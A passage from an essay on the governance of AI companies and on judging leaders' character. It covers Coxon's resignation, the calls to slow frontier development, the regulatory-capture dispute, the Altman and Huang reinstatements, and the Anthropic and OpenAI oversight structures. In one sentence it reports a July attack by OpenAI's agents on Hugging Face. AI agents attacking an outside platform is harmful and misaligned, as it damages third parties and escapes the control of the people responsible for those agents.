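Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but they stayed. He recalled that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

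Joseph Rotblat's departure changed almost nothing at Los Alamos. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. They admitted the file was worthless but insisted that he keep his reasons for leaving to himself. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues never heard the argument that might have persuaded some of them to follow him. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan in August 1945.

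Rotblat had far more influence after he left Los Alamos. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organisation. But forty years after leaving, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose. His doubt about his own future conduct is a reason for a board to be cautious about vouching for its chief executive's.

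### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views within two days. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

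Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is good evidence that he meant what he said. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) is more suspicious, pointing out that he had held a 2022 scholarship from the foundation of an Anthropic investor, and that the first accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups get money through another investor's fund. These connections may help explain why the post spread so fast, but a scholarship from four years earlier is a weak reason to doubt someone who gave up his shares.

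Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but he did not resign. The title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats such statements as a threat. That seems fair if Hubinger's work doesn't change the odds, but if it lowers them, his leaving could make everyone less safe, which is the "someone worse" argument applied to an employee.

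*AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) describes this dilemma using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (staying to change it). Rotblat had to give up his voice to leave, whereas Coxon gained one by leaving.

Coxon's effect is harder to judge. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation, but his stated reasons were faster AI progress since the summer and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Coxon probably affected the timing and the public's attention more than the leaders' opinions. Both companies continued to build more powerful models, and Coxon, one of the people most worried about those models, was no longer on the inside.

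### Calls to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of the leading companies asked the American government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is roughly what the racing model predicts.

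Altman did not sign. According to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), he thought the industry might need to slow down, but in a way that did not feel like collusion or regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests.

In his September essay, Amodei called for slowing AI development now. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the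 risk.

Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path. But they did not all mean the same thing by a slower pace. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would let the race continue out of outsiders' sight.

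On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he asked for legislation to slow the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model help build the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more cautious he thinks a company can be when its rivals have to wait too. One rival, Google, had released four models between mid-October and 18 November. Some politicians want the law to do more than slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

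### The dispute over motives

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, responded to the September calls by telling the companies to "go ahead". In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He added that they had selfish reasons to do so, because they could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He said he would conclude that they were attempting regulatory capture if they insisted on their preferred regulations first. He made the same charge against Amodei's November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

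Kinzinger explains that the capture could work because a giant company can easily pay for the staff and lawyers needed to deal with embedded evaluators, while a start-up may not be able to. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. If everyone slows down equally, the company in front keeps its lead.

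Trump raised nearly the opposite objection. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competition.

Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology and his company did not yet exist, so his shares in it cannot explain why he came to believe this. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said publicly that he hoped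 AI developers could cooperate instead of racing.

I think this refutes the charge that the leaders invented the danger to make money. It does not answer the milder charge that they sincerely believe in the danger but prefer whichever remedies suit them. We can judge that charge by looking at the remedies they propose. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's November proposals would apply only to the leading companies and would leave them liable for harm they cause. Both details count against regulatory capture. But Sacks also alleges that METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, is closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reporting, which is somewhat reassuring, but a regulator should still choose the evaluators.

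### Asking to be bound

A leader who asks for limits on her own power gives some evidence of good character, because she seems willing to be overruled. But a completely selfish leader might ask for the same limits, because they can raise her own chance of success. In the example with two very hostile teams, each has a 20 percent chance of building an AI that works, because it wins half the time and its AI then works 40 percent of the time. If a law forced both to choose complete safety, each would have a 50 percent chance. Even a team that could bind only itself, and prove it to its rival, would raise its chance to about 27 percent.

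Asking for a rule that binds everyone is therefore weak evidence of virtue. A leader gives stronger evidence by accepting burdensome limits before her rivals do, or by letting someone she did not choose enforce them. Anthropic adopted its delay and its 14-day wait before any law required them. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Zvi thinks the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors apparently did not see the measures as much of a sacrifice.

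Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, and in a race between two teams this could help a great deal. But the AI race has several leading companies, with Chinese developers not far behind, so it probably resembles the version of the model with more teams, in which one careful leader makes little difference.

A leader who asks for binding rules also admits that good character is not enough. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. This would be true even if he were as virtuous as his admirers believe, since he cannot choose who runs the other companies. Legislators can accept his point without deciding whether he is sincere, but they should write the rules themselves.

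## Removing a leader over conduct: OpenAI and Nvidia

The main AI laws give no regulator the power to remove a dishonest chief executive, so that falls to company boards. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia and had run it for 33 years, resigned under pressure in November 2026, and his board reinstated him eleven days later. Both boards had the legal power to refuse to take their leader back.

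### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of building AI that benefits humanity, rather than to investors. Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for the company. Any four of the six could dismiss Altman as chief executive.

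Toner later testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Sutskever then wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her accounts with the other people involved. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

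On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and heard the news about a minute before the public. By Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman and Brockman a new laboratory at Microsoft, and the company promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned.

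The employees had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees probably also admired Altman or wanted to save their work. But few had seen the evidence against him, so their letter is a better guide to what they stood to lose from his departure than to his honesty.

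The employees' threat to leave would have been much weaker without Microsoft's offer to hire them, because 700 people can't easily find equally good jobs in the same week. When executives warned that the company would collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Her reply was defensible in principle, since the directors did not have to protect the investors, but the staff would have continued the same research at Microsoft, which had no such mission and would not have answered to the nonprofit's board.

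Sutskever also signed the letter, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, without a board seat for the time being. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

Altman also accepted an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

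That finding settles very little, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for almost any honest reason and is almost never required to. The public could not learn from the summary whether Altman had misled the directors.

### The New Yorker investigation

Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that he was disappointed she was still raising these issues, and pointed to WilmerHale's conclusions.

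In April 2026, The New Yorker published a much longer account by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spent over a year on it and spoken to more than a hundred people. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they explain that the secret memos contained an accumulation of small episodes rather than a "smoking gun". Some were trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office, and Altman said he had probably been joking. Others were serious, such as the allegation that he had deceived directors and executives about the safety tests a product needed.

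Altman told the reporters that he disliked conflict and tended to please people, and that he had changed over time. Farrow found this fairly convincing. He thinks Altman usually believes what he is saying when he says it, and did not see him as a villain. But Altman's sincerity makes little difference to the role virtue of candour, because a leader who sincerely tells the board one thing and the engineers another leaves the directors as badly informed as a deliberate liar would.

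The reporters also spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life and found no evidence for them. Farrow said that Altman's rivals were pushing the rumours hard, in some cases through intermediaries paid by Elon Musk, who declined an interview. Anyone who investigates a powerful person's character should expect rivals to spread false stories, which make the true ones harder to notice.

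### Testimony under oath

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the company's charitable purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted both men removed from their posts. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and Altman's honesty became one of its main subjects.

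A lawyer asked Murati whether she had felt by autumn 2023 that Altman was not being candid with her. After a very long pause, she answered, "Not always," according to a reporter's post reproduced in Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had approved skipping a safety step, which she understood to be untrue. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her complaint that he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite".

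Altman rejected these descriptions. The Mendocino Voice reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman paused and said, "I think so." Pressed on whether he had misled people he worked with, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. It did not rule on their merits, so the verdict is no evidence either way about Altman's honesty.

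The testimony is better evidence than the memos because the witnesses risked prosecution for lying and Altman's lawyers could question them. But several witnesses had reasons to dislike Altman or to want OpenAI to fail. Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

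### Eleven days at Nvidia

In early November 2026, newspapers reported that Jensen Huang, who is married, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia's chips. American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* reports that American intelligence officials suspected China's Ministry of State Security of recruiting Alice Huang to gather information about Nvidia. No public investigation has established this, and China calls the allegation unsubstantiated.

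On Sunday 8 November the board announced an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife and that there was "no excuse". On Wednesday, reports emerged of a second affair, with an executive who worked directly under him. According to ABP Live's *Jensen Huang Resigns As Nvidia CEO After Reports Of Two Extramarital Affairs*, the directors met that day to discuss removing him. He resigned on Thursday, and Nvidia gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a longtime director, became the board's first chair.

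Huang's friends began lobbying for his return within hours. The Irish Times' *How Donald Trump was lobbied to bring back Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) describes a "war room" of investors and executives. Two of them published a letter urging the board to consider bringing him back, and another arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice-President JD Vance. Jones publicly insisted that Huang could not return, but Nvidia's shares were falling sharply. Over the weekend of 21 November, President Trump argued Huang's case to the directors. The directors met late on Sunday without telling even Kress, and announced the reinstatement on Monday morning.

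Nvidia gave two main reasons. After several discussions with Huang, the directors were "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead", and "input from senior levels of the United States government" had convinced them that he posed no national security risk. The directors had not finished their own investigation of the foreign intelligence effort but promised to complete it. They had also created a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls, and planned to hire a chief compliance officer.

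Neither reason is easy to check. Mollman notes in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia did not identify the officials or the information behind their assurances. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. But people can fail to be candid with their boards without breaking any law. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, says in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* that the board never explained why it now found Huang credible when he had not been candid about the relationships earlier.

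Trump spoke more openly about the reasons, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do." He also has a personal stake in Nvidia, though Huang has testified that Trump never mentioned it to him.

### Huang before the Senate

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. According to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he publicly admitted the affair with the executive who reported to him and said he had resigned because it broke the company's code of conduct. If so, the board took him back after he had broken a written rule, without telling the public about the breach or explaining why it no longer mattered.

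He said his relationship with Alice Huang began in late 2024 and ended around the start of 2026. In June 2025, after Megaspeed had resisted some inspections, Nvidia put the company on a list of those it would not sell to. The affair continued after he learned of this, though he could not recall when that was. He also confirmed that she had asked him for a job at Nvidia after leaving Megaspeed, and that he had asked his team to speak to her. Nvidia did not hire her.

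Huang denied giving her sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy. But he acknowledged that he had told neither the board nor the government about the relationship, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. He had held a federal security clearance, which requires holders to report foreign contacts. In the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026), he says his lawyers had advised him that he did not have to disclose the relationship.

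The senators also pressed Huang about smuggling in general. He said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. International Business Times' *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling* compares this testimony with his remark to reporters in May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules, had never knowingly diverted chips, and had found no proof against Megaspeed. He also said he had been slow to understand the company's place in geopolitics.

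The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang, "Your moral failings are your own," and said the Senate was concerned with whether he had endangered national security. That distinction is sensible. An affair is mostly a private matter, but hiding a relationship with an executive of a customer under investigation is not, because the directors needed to know about it to judge his decisions on selling to that customer. They could have applied a narrow conflict-of-interest rule without deciding whether Alice Huang was a spy or how Huang had behaved as a husband.

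The inquiry continues. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors. The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### The indispensable leader

OpenAI's board acted on complaints from inside the company, while Nvidia's acted on press reports. The two cases became more alike after each leader was removed.

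| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given for the departure | "Not consistently candid" | None at the time |
| Evidence the board published | None | None |
| Who wanted the leader back | Nearly all the staff, Microsoft and other investors | Investors, many staff, Trump and Vance |
| Money at stake | A share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion | Nearly $1 trillion of Nvidia's market value |
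| Time away | 5 days | 11 days |

In both companies, the leader's supporters argued that nobody else could do the job. A rough calculation shows how strong that argument can be. Nvidia's value rose by nearly $1 trillion, or about a third, on the day Huang returned, so investors apparently thought the company was worth around $3 trillion without him and $4 trillion with him. Suppose the directors cared only about shareholders and feared that his conduct might one day make the shares worthless. If the chance of this were 20 percent, the company would still be worth $3.2 trillion on average with him, more than the $3 trillion without him. The directors should dismiss him only if the chance were above 25 percent.

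The rise in the share price probably exaggerates Huang's importance, because investors were also relieved that the confusion had ended and that the government was backing the company. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a board that acts only for them ignores any greater harm to other people. A 20 percent chance of disaster would be far too high for a technology that could kill millions.

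OpenAI's directors did not have to maximise the value of anyone's shares, but they still depended on people who owned shares. The fear of collapse was also self-reinforcing. Once nearly all her colleagues were threatening to leave, an engineer who would happily have worked for a new chief executive had good reason to sign the letter, because she did not want to stay at a company with almost no staff. Investors who expect others to sell have a similar reason to sell first.

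Marantz describes Altman's main contribution as bringing technical talent and investors together, which depends on getting people to trust him. A character criterion is hard to apply to this kind of leader because his persuasiveness makes him harder to judge and harder to replace.

Leaders can also make themselves indispensable, deliberately or not. Huang closely controlled his subordinates, and Nvidia had no formal succession plan and, until he resigned, no board chair. KTVU's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affairs scandal and Congressional scrutiny* quotes Jo-Ellen Pozner, a business professor who thinks this suggests he had been controlling the board as well as the company. A leader's job becomes safer the longer he neglects to prepare a successor, so a board should treat that neglect as misconduct in itself.

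Neither company tested whether it could manage without its leader. Kress had time to present one strong earnings report, and OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in five days. Both companies might have suffered badly or recovered within a year.

### Bad judgement or weak boards?

Someone who doubts that outsiders can judge character could cite OpenAI. The directors relied heavily on one executive's memo, which relied heavily on another executive's screenshots. Farrow and Marantz later had far more time and evidence, but the people they interviewed still disagreed about Altman. Some called him sociopathic, others thought he was a dysfunctional manager, and some defended him. The directors' standard was also very vague, because hardly anyone is consistently candid and the directors did not say how much candour they required.

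However, Sutskever and Murati, whose evidence mattered most, turned against the dismissal without saying that Altman had been honest. Murati testified that he had deceived her, but also that she had wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing the letter. They seem to have accepted the judgement of his character but thought that acting on it would do too much damage to OpenAI.

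The facts are even less disputed at Nvidia, where Huang admits that he broke the code of conduct and did not tell the board about Alice Huang. The directors may have learned something reassuring in their talks with him, but they have not said what. The falling share price and the president's calls explain their change of mind at least as well as any such reassurance.

So the two failures count more against the boards than against judging character. OpenAI's directors may still have been wrong to dismiss Altman. Sutskever said in his deposition that they had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. A slower board might have given Altman a formal warning, or found that some of Murati's accounts were misunderstandings.

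Both boards already had enough legal power to remove their leader. Huang owns about 3.5 percent of Nvidia and, unlike some founders, has no special shares that would let him outvote everyone else. OpenAI's directors had the four votes required, but they also needed a successor who was ready to take over, support from important partners, and an accusation that people could check. If Murati's account of the safety step is right, the company's lawyers could have confirmed it in an afternoon. An announcement that Altman had misreported the lawyers' advice would have been much harder to dismiss as a vague personal grievance. The directors may have kept quiet to protect their sources and avoid a lawsuit, but their silence let Altman explain the dismissal in his own way.

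A board could also suspend a leader while independent investigators work, as nuclear weapons programmes do. This would give the deputy a fair chance to show whether they can do the job. But a suspension can drag on, and an innocent leader may never fully recover from it. Nvidia already had investigators at work when Huang resigned, and could have waited for their findings.

A falling share price would put less pressure on an outside regulator than on a board. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that companies like OpenAI cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. In Britain, the regulator that banned Staley did not depend on Barclays for income, and its staff did not depend on his friends for their jobs. But at Nvidia, the strongest pressure to reinstate the leader came from the government, so a regulator that the president could overrule might have given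 way even faster than the board did.

Nvidia's investigation could still produce findings against Huang. The directors would then have to decide whether to dismiss a man whose candour they have already vouched for. A person familiar with the company's leadership told Bloomberg that the directors might also be vulnerable if he retaliates.

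## Company structures and outside checks at AI companies

OpenAI's directors reinstated Altman in 2023 after staff and investors pressed them to. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 under a structure that should resist such pressure better. Its seven founders control most of the general votes, and a separate trust chooses most of the directors. This makes it harder for investors to override the founders' idea of the public good, but it does not necessarily protect the public from the founders.

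### The seven stewards

Anthropic called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders act through Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, this share keeps its voting weight even if Anthropic issues more stock.

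In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) put each founder's stake in the company early that year at slightly less than 2 percent. Together, the founders therefore own less than a seventh of the company, but they can outvote everyone else.

The arrangement is a character judgement written into corporate law, but it names people instead of traits. Anthropic's founders in effect certified themselves, whereas senior British bankers have to satisfy a regulator. A founder loses their place in Founder LLC by leaving the company, dying or selling too many shares, and can also lose it for "cause". But no one regularly reviews whether the seven are still good stewards, which is a serious gap if power changes people.

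The founders have some evidence in their favor besides their pledge to charity. Anthropic told investors that it had passed up commercially attractive products, such as image and video generators, to keep its computing power for research and safety. This shows some restraint about money, but it is much weaker evidence that the founders would accept being overruled, because hardly anyone has been in a position to overrule them.

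Sharing the votes among seven founders is safer than giving them all to one. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four can decide an ordinary question, and Dario Amodei cannot decide one alone. If no majority agrees, Founder LLC's votes generally follow the split among ordinary shareholders, which would leave the decision to investors in the public market.

The protection this gives depends on how independently the seven think. They include Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and colleagues who left OpenAI together in 2020. Hume's worry about party loyalty applies to them, since they are friends who have shared a mission for years. They might stop one of the group from stealing, but they would be less likely to notice a mistake that seemed natural to all of them.

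### Who picks the trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against investors' returns. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form does not make directors accountable to the public. The trust is supposed to supply that accountability. It elects and removes four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

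*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of the lawyers who designed the trust, describes how its trustees are chosen. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who then choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the others can regularly reconsider a colleague. The public has no part in this process, and only the company and certain large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms.

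The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By mid-2026 only three trustees were serving: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston, who teaches business ethics, thought these three might represent foreign policy and economic concerns well, but worried that they had less expertise on the risk of losing control of AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who cannot assess a danger themselves have to rely on the founders' account of it, which makes their independence less useful.

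The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit finds no such power in the prospectus. The trustees could replace the four directors they control with people who would dismiss him, but this would take longer than a single vote, and the new directors would face the same threats from staff and investors that OpenAI's directors faced.

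People who know the arrangement disagree about how likely that is. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening.

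The founders also have some influence over the trust's side of the board. In April 2026, Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei among the four directors the trust had appointed, so the majority meant to be independent of the founders included one of them. She has since moved to a shareholder-elected seat, but according to KSL, she also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors for that job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The trust was created to check the founders, but its control of the board has made it easier for one of them to help choose directors.

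### Can investors still dissolve the trust?

Before Anthropic went public, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe and said that the required majority would grow over time, but Anthropic did not publish its size. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

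Outside investors probably can no longer dissolve the trust on their own. They have at most 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters, so they cannot form a majority without Founder LLC. Libnanews notes that changes to the trust's special share follow separate conditions, which leaves some doubt about what a very large majority of outside investors could do. On Zvi's reading, it is the founders and employees together who can overrule the trust.

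If he is right, the flotation turned the failsafe from a way to protect investors from the trustees into a way to protect the founders from them. Yet the trustees are supposed to choose directors who will watch the founders. A trustee who wants to keep her post now has more reason to avoid offending the founders than to avoid offending the market.

The employees' consent is some protection. They vote on a few special matters through another class of shares, and Zvi reports that each employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Companies rarely give people power in proportion to their generosity. A pledge costs a lot, so it is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. But generous employees are not necessarily candid, and they may admire the founders too much to vote against them. Early employees also tend to have more shares to pledge,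 so the rule rewards long service as well as good character.

### When the founders leave

The founders' control ends if too few of them remain. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. When the transition ends, the company cancels the founders' special share and the employees' voting shares without paying for them. The founders therefore keep control for at least 18 months after the fifth founder leaves.

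According to The Straits Times, "co-founders or their successors" count towards the minimum. If founders can pass on their places, the stewards may eventually include people nobody has described as distinctly equipped. Zvi expects the founders to keep control until well after the date Anthropic expects for the singularity, when AI would transform the world beyond recognition. A rule about what happens after the founders' control ends may not matter much by then.

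Once the founders' share is gone, the trust keeps its right to choose most of the board, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest. The directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups. This slows a hostile takeover, which is reasonable for a company that fears its technology falling into authoritarian hands, but it also slows the removal of a bad director by shareholders.

### The OpenAI Foundation

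OpenAI has no equivalent of Founder LLC. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company but appoints all its directors. Fried and Reiter trace most of the foundation's powers to October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for allowing OpenAI to restructure. On safety and security, the company's directors must now consider only its mission, not profits. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

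That is a prior check, which Anthropic's trust lacks. But the people who hold it are not very independent of the people they check. Nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, and the foundation's directors choose their own successors. The chair of the safety committee, at least, may not be a director of the company. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected the current board. This arrangement falls well short of Madison's rule about appointments.

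| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses four of seven; founders and other shareholders choose three | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Who chooses the trustees or foundation directors? | Those already serving, after consulting the company | Those already serving |
| Can these people halt a release? | Not directly | Yes, through the safety committee |
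| Who can overrule them? | Founders together with employees, on Zvi's reading | State attorneys general, if the foundation neglects its mission |

The attorneys general are the most valuable part of OpenAI's structure, because Altman does not appoint them and investors cannot dismiss them. But they also oversee thousands of other organisations, so while they would probably notice if the foundation abandoned its safety committee, they might never learn that the committee had stopped asking hard questions.

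### Less congenial successors

The trust and the foundation are mission guardians, people or bodies that can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. Fried and Reiter found only three companies, the two AI companies and an ice-cream maker, that had combined such guardians with investors whose interests might sharply conflict with the mission.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their arguments in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value.

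In 2022 Unilever gave the partner a permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, against the wishes of Ben & Jerry's directors. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025. The new owner imposed a term limit that forced out the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned. Some of them are challenging the changes in court.

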